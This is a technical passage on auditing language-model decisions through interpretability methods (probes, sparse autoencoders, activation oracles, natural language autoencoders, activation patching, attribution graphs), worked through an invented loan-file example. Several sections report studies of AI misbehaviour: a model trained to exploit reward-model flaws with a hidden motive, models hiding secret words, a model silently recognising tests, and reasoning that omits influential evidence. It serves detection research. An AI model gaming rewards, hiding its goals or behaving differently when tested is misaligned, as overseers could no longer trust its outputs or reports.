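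These studies also distinguish between letting the model recompute its attention after a deletion and holding the attention at its original values. In the first run of the two-head example, the head gave 0.9 of its attention to "missed" and 0.1 to "repaid", and contributed +0.8 to "decline". Deleting the content of "missed" while holding the weights fixed changes the contribution to −0.1, a drop of 0.9. If the head can move all its attention to "repaid", the contribution becomes −1, a drop of 1.8. The 0.9 is the word's contribution in the actual run. The 1.8 is the difference the word's absence would have made, which is usually what a complaint is about.

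Redundant passages distort the results in another way. Suppose the logit of "decline" is 1 higher if the missed payments appear in the credit report, the bank statements or both. Deleting one passage at a time gives both a score of zero. Deleting passages at random works better, because both are missing in a quarter of the runs. A linear model fitted to these runs gives each passage a score of 0.5. It correctly predicts that the logit falls by 1 when both are missing, but wrongly predicts a fall of 0.5 when only one is. Cohen-Wang and colleagues accept this limitation for AT2, which doesn't account for interactions between parts of the input.

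In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) propose testing each selection of passages twice, once by keeping only those passages and once by removing only those. With Llama-3-8B, keeping only the passage that the TokenShapley method ranked highest recovered 46% of the accuracy gained from the full context. Removing it lost only 6% of that gain, which suggests that other passages contained much of the same information. Either test alone would have misrepresented how much the passage mattered.

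The model's own knowledge can also make a passage redundant. Trinh and colleagues compared a model with a version fine-tuned on some of the texts that later appeared in its prompts, and checked whether four attribution methods ranked the passages the same way for both. For Llama-3-8B, agreement was between 0.36 and 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. They conclude that the methods are unfaithful when the model already knows the content. This conclusion seems too strong, because a model that has learned a fact may depend less on reading it, and the scores should then change. Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by separating the passages that influenced a statement from those that merely support it.

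The result still affects how we should interpret low scores. Suppose the loan file contains a note that the incomes of self-employed people fluctuate. Deleting the note may not change the output, because the model already learned this in training. The note's score of zero would then be correct, but the applicant's self-employment may still have counted against him. To find out, the investigator would have to change his occupation in the file and run the model again.

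## Studies that read information and concepts from stored activations

Attention weights show where a head took information from, but not what the information was. To find that out, an investigator has to look at the activations. If she suspects that self-employment counted against the loan applicant, she can test a stored residual vector for information about his occupation. Methods range from small classifiers that detect one property to language models that describe a vector in English.

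### Linear probes

A linear probe multiplies each entry of an activation x by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · x + b)

To train a probe for self-employment, the investigator runs the model on several thousand loan files for which she already knows the occupation, and saves the residual vector at the same layer and position each time. She adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the known answers as closely as possible, then checks the probe on other files. The model doesn't change. Suppose the vectors had two entries instead of 4,096, and training produced w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. For a stored vector of (2, −1), the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82.

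Applying a trained probe takes one vector of about 8 KB and a few thousand multiplications. Training it takes much more data than a record of the disputed run, because the investigator needs vectors from many labelled files, all from the same model.

Some probes combine vectors from many positions. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, compared a plain average, an average with learned weights, and a method called covariance pooling:

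C = (1/N) (XL)ᵀ(XR)

X contains the vectors of all N positions, one per row, and the learned matrices L and R reduce each vector to a few numbers. C contains the average products of these numbers, so it captures how they vary together. Suppose two entries of the vectors are (1, 1) at half the positions in one text and (−1, −1) at the rest, while in a second text they alternate between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A recorder that keeps only average vectors would lose the difference between the texts, because the average is zero in both. The average product of the two entries preserves it, since it is 1 in the first text and −1 in the second.

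### Information that is present and information that is used

A probe can be accurate because the probe itself has learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with a control task, in which they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The labels mean nothing, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe reaches 95% on a real property of the loan file and 90% on random labels, the 95% is weak evidence that the model had worked out the property.

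Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model used the information. To test whether it did, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) trained a linear probe in *Amnesic Probing*, removed the direction it relied on from the activations, and repeated this until linear probes no longer worked. They then measured how much the model's predictions had changed. A probe's accuracy in predicting a property was a poor guide to how much that property mattered to the model. This test requires intervening in the running model, so stored vectors alone aren't enough.

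A failed probe can also mislead. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments with image classifiers that methods for removing a concept's linear traces can leave information about it in the covariance, where a quadratic probe could still recover it. So if a linear probe finds no trace of the applicant's postcode at layer 20, the layer may still contain it in another form. Amnesic probing is limited in the same way because it removes only what linear probes can detect.

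### Confidence and undisclosed evidence in a forecasting model

Sarfati and colleagues used probes to predict, from the activations of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, whether the model's answers would turn out to be correct. The model reads a question about a future event and several news articles, writes out its reasoning, and gives an answer with a stated probability that it is correct. The researchers chose covariance pooling at layer 21 of 36.

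The model was overconfident. Among 3,020 test answers, those with a stated confidence of about 0.75 were correct 44% of the time, and those at 0.93 were correct 70%. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers across groups of answers, weighted by group size, was 0.093 for the stated confidence and 0.044 for the probe. But the probe was no better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Each method gave a randomly chosen correct answer more confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one in about 76% of pairs.

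The probe had an advantage in this comparison because its training included the outcomes of thousands of forecasts, while the stated confidence was used uncorrected. In a separate mathematics test, Sarfati and colleagues corrected the stated confidence of a model trained to report it well. The corrected confidence had a calibration error of 0.125, slightly lower than the probe's 0.143, but the probe still separated correct from incorrect answers better.

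Another experiment tested whether the written reasoning discloses the evidence that influenced a forecast. Removing one article at a time from 354 questions gave 1,303 comparisons. The stated probability moved by more than 0.05 in 460 of them. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would between repeated answers to the same prompt. Each probability was an average of three answers, so some of the 460 shifts may be due to chance.

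In the 107 cases where the reasoning didn't change, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time. Sarfati and colleagues also added a misleading article to each of 489 questions. Over all 1,792 comparisons, the size of the probe's shift had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the shift in the forecast. The correlation was 0.22 for changes in the reasoning text, which they measured only when they removed articles.

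From a record of one run, the probe in Sarfati and colleagues' study could estimate whether the answer was correct, but it could not show which article was responsible, because each shift is a difference between two runs. To find out whether an article mattered, the researchers had to remove it and run the model again, and the new forecast already showed the effect. Their description of the probe as a lie detector is therefore too generous for an investigator who has a record of only one run.

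Eternis, which developed the forecaster, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, collaborated on the study. Goodfire's agentic platform, Silico, ran the experiments autonomously with human feedback, and the researchers say they carefully reviewed the designs, findings and code. Goodfire has an interest in showing that the probes and the platform work, so an independent replication would be valuable.

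### Sparse autoencoders as a form of compression

Probes can find only the properties someone thought to look for, but a sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels. It compresses an activation into a sparse code, made up of the strengths of the few active features. Its decoder then rebuilds an approximation of the activation from this code.

An activation of (3, 4, 0.5) might be encoded with a dictionary of two features, "missed payment" with direction (1, 0, 0) and "bank statement" with direction (0, 1, 0). The code is (3, 4), the reconstruction is (3, 4, 0), and the residual error is (0, 0, 0.5). The error is only 1% of the activation's squared length. But if the later layers multiply the third entry by 4 when they compute the logit of "decline", the missing part contributes 2 points to that logit. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and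 colleagues (2026) list reconstruction error among the general limits of methods that approximate a trained model with an external tool.

A log of the strongest features loses more information. If it keeps only one feature, it records the example as "bank statement, 4" and omits the missed payment. In a real model with 100 active features at each position, a log of the top 15 omits the other 85 and the residual error. Strong features also aren't necessarily important, because their directions may have little effect on the output, and the log may omit weaker features that have a large effect.

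The list also depends on the dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the models that score answers during training. The Haiku model had learned about these flaws from invented documents describing a fictional Oxford study. In earlier work, an AI agent investigating the model succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included these documents, but failed with one trained without them.

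Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder only on general data. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. An investigator reading a log of its features would have seen the habits but not that they were ways of exploiting a reward model. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder trained on web text might have no feature for a pattern that occurs only in one bank's loan files. If the operator saved the complete residual vectors, someone could apply a better autoencoder to them later, which isn't possible with only a list of features.

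### Asking a model about an activation

Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made them by fine-tuning copies of the models they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt contains the layer number, a placeholder token for each stored vector, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the stored vector v to the residual vector h at the placeholder:

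h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

This gives v the same length as h, so the oracle receives the direction of the stored vector but not its original length.

The oracles learned from about a million training examples to answer questions about system prompts, classify texts, and predict up to 20 tokens before or after the stored vectors. Training took ten GPU hours for a model with 8 billion parameters. The oracles then had to find secrets in models they had not seen in training. For one test, researchers had trained 20 models to give hints about a secret word without using it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The word wasn't in the input, so the oracle could not have copied it.

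An oracle's correct answer is harder to interpret when it could be inferred from the input. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text. The injectivity theorem implies that activations nearly always contain enough information for this, at least in principle. If an investigator asks whether the loan model represented the applicant as a risk, the oracle might recover the two missed payments and give its own assessment of the applicant instead of the loan model's.

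The question can also influence the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles with a simple recipe and found that simple rewordings of the questions changed the scores by up to 10%. One oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names when asked about a response concerning electronic locks. They found such fabrications harder to recognise than those in unprompted descriptions, because the oracle can build a plausible story around the question. It would therefore be risky to start an investigation with a question like "Did self-employment count against him?"

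### Describing an activation without a question

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes an activation without being asked anything specific. Anthropic's version, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced, consists of two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a text z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only this text and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

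‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the English text as taking the place of the sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

All activations are first scaled to a length of 1. If an activation and its reconstruction have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the squared error is 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2. The score, the fraction of variance explained, compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If that error is 0.8, the score is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75.

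This objective doesn't require readable English, so the researchers first asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise texts as if describing what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Training both parts of the autoencoder on these summaries raised the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for texts that led to better reconstructions, and trained the reconstructor on the same texts. The finished versions scored 0.6 to 0.8. They may still reflect what Claude imagined, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduced unknown biases.

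One application examined whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised safety and ability tests as tests without mentioning it. The researchers generated descriptions of the activations at 50 random positions in each response and counted the response as test-aware if any description indicated that the model recognised a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses were test-aware, and in 7 of those 10, the model's own text never mentioned a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions also counted as test-aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

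No one can check directly what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how the measure responded to changed conditions. More realistic versions of the prompts generally lowered it, and adding a vector associated with being tested to the model's activations raised it. These results are good evidence that the descriptions contain information about the activations, but they don't show that each sentence in a description is accurate. The researchers present the measure as suitable only for comparisons.

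Agents equipped with an NLA could also identify the hidden motive of the model trained to exploit reward models, without access to the training data. Developers now use NLA descriptions when investigating new models, mainly for hypotheses to test by other means.

### Invented details and borrowed knowledge

The NLA's descriptions contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that themes were more reliable than details. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA's description included a specific source that wasn't in the text. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring positions were more likely to be true. Looking for this recurrence was the researchers' best check, but an investigator with only one vector can't use it.

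*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model had to answer questions about the source text from the description alone and pick the real continuation from ten candidates. Another judge compared every claim with the source text.

| Model described | Questions answered correctly | Correct continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
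|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A description can therefore identify its source text very well even though most of its claims have no support there. The unsupported claims in the last column may include true ones, because a correct statement about the model's plans would count as unsupported if the text didn't mention them. Others are inventions. For a text that gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description offered "Kristopher Ellis", among other names.

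Training doesn't reliably reduce these errors. In Anthropic's models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. If the verbaliser invents a lender's name when describing the loan file, the name might still help the reconstructor produce a vector typical of credit reports, and training would then reward the verbaliser for it.

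A description can also add true information without earning a higher reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two directions, but the average of left and right is still zero, so the expected error of the best guess doesn't change. Lek and colleagues therefore designed a reward that uses all the activations that fit a description instead of only their average. This reward kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

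So a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that a description is true. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the true account of an activation scored higher than accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it scored higher than fluent versions of itself with one, two or four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also describes reconstructions that depend on a claim's wording even though the claim is false. An investigator could use the score to tell whether a description belongs to the disputed loan file, but not whether it gives the right number of missed payments.

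Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by adding a short final training phase in which a judge rewarded true statements about the text and penalised false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge can check statements only against the text, so the method does not directly verify statements about what the model was thinking.

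Some statements may come from the verbaliser's own knowledge, a risk that Fel and colleagues also point out. In the reward-model experiment, the NLA sometimes named the fictional Oxford study, although its training data didn't include the invented documents. Its verbaliser had started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its parameters already contained knowledge of the study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as a way to bring out what the model knows. But it is a problem when investigating a complaint about one output, because a fact stored in the verbaliser's parameters may not have been present in the activation.

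### From a description to a cause

An accurate description of an activation would not by itself show what changed the output. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such readings help to identify what did. They collected unexpected behaviour from real conversations and measured what happened when they edited the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min", although they didn't work as limits. After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 responses.

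Claude Opus 4.8 then received a transcript and a proposed edit, and had to estimate whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some trials it could also use an activation oracle, an NLA, or a list of the 15 strongest sparse autoencoder features at each chosen position. None of the three improved its predictions for either model studied. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini-3.1-Pro made the predictions. The tools could only read activations, so this is one of the closest available tests of what an investigator could learn from a log.

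The readings usually contained both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's text explicitly named the cause in only 0.6% of cases. For the loan file, the readings would mention self-employment and rejection without indicating that one led to the other.

Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit in a test with misleading hints. A model answered multiple-choice questions in which a small square marked the correct option 30 times and then a wrong one. When the model got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the mark to see whether the answer changed. A judge tried to infer from the NLA's description whether the hint had caused the error. Performance improved only during the first 100 training steps, and changes that helped on other tests didn't help here. The researchers suggest that the activations may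 contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) also found that better reconstruction of activations did not necessarily mean better reconstruction of behaviour.

Training on measured effects works better. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026, *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*) deleted parts of many prompts and ran a reasoning model ten times on each version. They then trained a copy of that model to predict the effect of each deletion from the original transcript. The trained copy predicted these effects better than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did from the same transcripts. Training only a small prediction network on top of an unchanged copy, which is close to ordinary probing, did worse. Like the calibrated attention scores, this method learns from experiments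 on other inputs, and its answer for a particular loan file is still a prediction.

### What to save for a later reading

What an investigator finds can depend on the layer. In the model trained to exploit reward models, an NLA for a layer just before the middle mentioned reward models, while NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through didn't. Bazzani and Mossing could detect some secret words more easily in early layers than in the layer their NLA was trained on. They got better results on such words with an NLA that takes vectors from 28 layers at once. For the loan file, stored activations take up 82 MB for one layer and about 2.3 GB for 28.

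The choice of positions matters just as much. In one evaluation, Anthropic's measure of test awareness indicated less awareness than the model's own written statements did, because the 50 sampled positions mostly missed the short passage where the model mentioned being tested. If a concept appears at 1% of positions, 50 random samples miss it about 60% of the time. Averaging neighbouring vectors saves space, but its effect on detection depends on the concept. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging made secret words harder to detect, because they appeared mainly at the start of the response. It made signs that the model knew it was inventing facts easier to detect, as long as the average didn't extend beyond the invented passage.

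It makes sense to save vectors at all positions and decode only some of them. Decoding every position of the loan file would produce about 5 million tokens, at 500 tokens per description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider texts of more than about ten thousand tokens impractical to decode in full.

For a linear probe, the operator can calculate how much precision is enough. Rounding every entry to the nearest multiple of δ changes the total before the σ by at most

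(δ/2) × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

If 4,096 weights have an average size of 0.01 and δ is 0.01, the limit is about 0.2. A total of 1.5 could then become anything from 1.3 to 1.7, and the probability would stay between 0.78 and 0.85. The actual change is usually much smaller because rounding errors partly cancel. Oracles and NLAs have no such simple formula, so the operator should decode full and rounded copies of the same vectors and compare the results. An NLA can use vectors scaled to a length of 1, but probes and sparse autoencoders may also need the original length, which adds one number per vector.

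The record also has to identify the exact model version, because a decoder learns what directions mean in one model, and the same coordinates can mean something else in another. The decoder may still work after small updates. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs work on lightly fine-tuned versions of the original model with little loss in variance explained, although variance explained is a weak test of whether the descriptions are true. The operator should also keep the decoder, its prompt and the factor it uses to scale activations, because the verbaliser's output is sensitive to that factor. An investigator also needs the input tokens to check whether "two missed payments" was in the file or only in the description.

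## Causal experiments that intervene inside the model

A probe may find information about self-employment in the loan model's activations without showing that it affected the decision. An investigator who still has the model can test this by replacing the activation and continuing the run to see whether the decision changes. These experiments give the most direct evidence about mechanism, but they require access to the model, not just a record of the run, and their results can mislead even with full access.

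### Activation patching on the loan file

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with its value from a run on a different input. The second input usually keeps the overall structure of the first but changes the information under study, as in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026). The numbers in the following example are invented.

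The investigator first runs the original file and saves the activations. The logit of "decline" is 5.0 and that of "approve" is 4.4, so "decline" leads by 0.6. She then writes a contrast file that describes the two payments as "early" instead of "missed". Each word is one token long, so the token positions in the two files match. In the contrast run, the logits are 3.2 and 5.6, so the lead of "decline" is −2.4. Changing this one fact lowers the lead by 3.0.

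Next, she runs the contrast file again but interrupts the model after layer 20. She overwrites the residual vector at the final position with the one from the original run and lets the remaining layers finish. The lead is now −0.3. If d stands for the lead, the share of the difference that the patch restored is

(d_patched − d_contrast) / (d_original − d_contrast) = (−0.3 + 2.4) / (0.6 + 2.4) = 0.7

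So one vector restored 70% of the difference, although the model would still output "approve". Repeating the experiment at other layers and positions might give these shares:

| Patched after layer | At "missed" | At the final position |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 0% |
| 15 | 60% | 35% |
| 25 | 5% | 95% |

This pattern would suggest that attention heads moved the information to the final position between layers 5 and 25. To find them, the investigator could patch the output of each head in those 20 layers separately, which takes 640 runs. She would learn nothing from a high share at the final position of the last layer, because the logits depend only on that vector and patching it must restore 100%.

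She should also patch in the other direction, inserting activations from the contrast run into the original run. If two heads carry information about the missed payments and either is enough to produce "decline", patching one head's original activations into the contrast run restores the whole difference, but replacing one head's activations in the original run changes nothing. If the model needs both heads, the first patch changes nothing and the second removes the whole difference.

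Ablation is a cruder test because it replaces the activation with zeros or with an average over many texts. According to Kadem and Zheng, averages reduce the risk of creating activations that never occur in normal operation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) notes other researchers' finding that small details of the ablation method can greatly change the scores for circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task. The results may also depend on the contrast file. Replacing "missed" with "early" tests something different from deleting the payments, and the two experiments may identify different heads.

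A stored summary can't replace these experiments, which need the model's weights, a contrast file and new forward passes. Even a full record of the original run provides only the vector to insert. Attention weights averaged over heads can't be inserted because no layer takes them as input. A list of active features can be turned back into an approximate vector, but any change in the output could then come from the reconstruction error.

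### From single patches to attribution graphs

Patching shows where an effect passes through the model, but not what the activations at those places represent. Ameisen and colleagues, a team at Anthropic, developed attribution graphs to show both the steps and their meaning. They first train a cross-layer transcoder. While a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can take the MLP's place. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

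aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σₖ W_decᵏ→ˡ aᵏ, for all layers k up to l

Here xˡ is the residual vector, aˡ contains the strengths of the features at layer l, and ŷˡ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, so only a few features are active at a time.

Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder produces a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of test cases. The test excluded easy predictions, but a replacement that often predicts a different token is still a poor basis for explaining the original.

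Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add back the difference between each real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction of it, and fix the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors at their original values. The output then matches the original exactly, but this isn't evidence that the features are right. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the added differences make up for whatever the transcoder misses, so even a transcoder with no features would produce an exact match.

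The graph has four kinds of nodes, for the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. The edge from a source s to a target t is the source's activity multiplied by a weight:

A = aₛ wₛₜ

A feature's input before the threshold is the sum of its incoming edges. In an invented graph for the loan file, a "missed payment" feature with an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the input of a "credit risk" feature. A "high income" feature with an activity of 2 and a weight of −0.4 subtracts 0.8, and an error node adds 0.3, for a total of 1.0. The investigator can trace the first two contributions further back, but not the third, because the error node has no incoming edges.

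Graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts. Pruning removes about nine in ten nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and researchers group similar features by hand into "supernodes". In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the transcoder has about 235 active features per token, so the loan file would start with more than 2 million feature nodes.

### Testing a graph in the original model

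*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" led to "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". A shortcut also led to "Austin" without the "Texas" step.

The researchers then intervened in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and the model produced other state capitals. In another experiment, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. The swap is the stronger test because damage to the model could easily make "Austin"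 less likely but would be unlikely to produce "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust these choices to fit the results.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* treats a graph as a hypothesis about the original model until an intervention supports it. An investigator who reads a graph for the loan file without intervening on the original model has explained only the replacement model.

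### How often graphs help and how well they predict

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from these successes, and even those graphs show only a small part of the model's computation. A 10,000-token loan file would probably be harder to analyze, since graphs grow with the length of the prompt. In the graph for one obfuscated malware request, nearly all the nodes on the request itself were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the words that caused it.

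For a more systematic test, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. They compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect that removing the first had on the second in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72. A graph is therefore useful for choosing which interventions to try, but it will sometimes be wrong about a particular connection.

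The local replacement model predicts the effects of a change less accurately across more layers. The researchers made the same small change in it and in the original model, then compared the effects in later layers. One layer later, the directions of the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably with each further layer. A single step in a graph is therefore more reliable than a chain of steps from the credit report to the output.

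The interventions also test less than they seem to. They hold the MLP outputs in the chosen layers at calculated values, so some direct effects between features must agree with the graph. Only effects further along test the graph, and Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the model's output. Removing a feature was often not enough to change the output, so the researchers had to push it to a negative value, and they usually picked the range of layers with the largest effect. Changing a feature's activity from 3 to −3, for example, is twice as large a change as removing it. An output change produced this way shows that the feature can influence the output, but overstates how much the output depended on it.

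The agreement can be uneven, even within a single arithmetic problem. Haiku correctly completes "36+59=" with 95, and its graph has separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same pattern, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91.

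### Why a head attended where it did

Fixing the attention patterns makes the edges easy to calculate, but the graph then leaves out why a head attended to one position instead of another. In one test, Haiku was given a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with the options 1776 (A), 1945 (B) and 1865 (C). The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question, but did not show how the model had selected that option. A graph for the loan file could likewise show that "decline" depended on the credit report without showing why the model had attended to it.

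Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to attention scores, the numbers that the softmax turns into weights. Leaving aside the division by √d, the score for a query position q and a key position k is

score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

where W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. A sparse autoencoder writes each residual vector x as a sum of features, a constant and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of features.

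Suppose, using invented numbers, that a "decision requested" feature is active at the final position with a strength of 2, and a "negative credit event" feature is active at "missed" with a strength of 3. If the head's matrices give this pair a weight of 0.4, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.4 = 2.4 to the score. If all the other terms add up to 0.1, the score is 2.5, and this pair accounts for most of it. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge in the graph. The investigator can use these contributions to choose which heads to examine.

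In the multiple-choice example, the heads that carried the answer responded to "correct answer" features at option B. When the researchers suppressed these features at option B and added them to the wrong options, the model's answer changed. Error nodes hid the earlier steps, so it remained unclear how the model had recognised 1945 as correct.

When Haiku answered questions about a banana's colour, some heads attended to "banana" if the stated colour fitted and others did so if it didn't. This surprised the researchers, who had expected Haiku to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question. When they replaced "yellow" features with "red" ones in the input to these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The original graphs could not have shown this mechanism, because it depended on where the heads attended.

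The method explains attention scores but not attention weights, and a position's weight can rise because the scores at other positions fell. The researchers still have to look for such effects by hand. They also replaced the transcoder with sparse autoencoders at every layer, which made the heads easier to separate but gave up the simple linear path through the MLPs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead splits the space of queries and keys into a few readable components. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, now offers graphs that include attention.

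### Checks by other researchers

Anthropic produced most of this evidence about its own method. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues later published replications and extensions with researchers from Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes a test on GPT-2, using a task in which the model has to choose a larger number. Earlier researchers had already studied the circuit for this task. Goodfire again found meaningful structure using the transcoder, but also saw hints that transcoder replacements may divide a mechanism differently from the original model.

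*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this problem in a small model of logical operations with a known mechanism. The transcoder turned multi-step computations into sums of single steps, which it can do because each feature can write directly to later layers. If the loan model infers "credit risk" from the missed payments and then "decline" from the credit risk, the graph could show a direct edge from the payments to the output. It would include the right input but omit the intermediate step, which an engineer might want to repair.

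The usual training objective can encourage this, because it rewards the transcoder for using few features. The longer write-up of the study also reports preliminary signs of the problem in real language models, where cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behaviour. This work was done in a one-week sprint, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is. Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a possible case. When their model had to match Copenhagen with its country, single-layer transcoders showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph left this out.

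Investigators can avoid such distortions by building circuits from the model's own neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features. Neurons are part of the original model, so they leave no reconstruction error. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, however, transcoders did better than neurons on every measure, including how easy the units were to interpret. The two studies used different comparisons. An investigator may have to choose between units that are exact and units she can understand.

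Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model sort features into supernodes using the features' descriptions. It found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts like the one about Dallas. This makes labelling much easier, but finding a "Texas" group doesn't show that the answer depended on it.

*DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs it studied in an image generator with transcoders. The pictures kept their overall composition but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. A similar loss of detail would matter for a model reading a loan file, where the decision may depend on one digit.

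### Later layers can compensate

The remaining problems would exist even with a perfect replacement model, or with none at all. One is that removing a component can change what later components do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers from a language model with 7 billion parameters while it completed factual statements. Another attention layer often compensated for part of the loss by contributing more. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have caused backups to develop.

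Suppose a head adds 1.5 to the logit of "decline". When an investigator removes it, a later head adds 1.0 more, so the logit falls by only 0.5. As with deleted words, the effect of the head's absence (0.5) differs from its contribution to the actual run (1.5). She can measure that contribution by holding the later heads at their original outputs during the ablation. If the later head had compensated for the whole 1.5, an ordinary ablation would have suggested that the first head did nothing.

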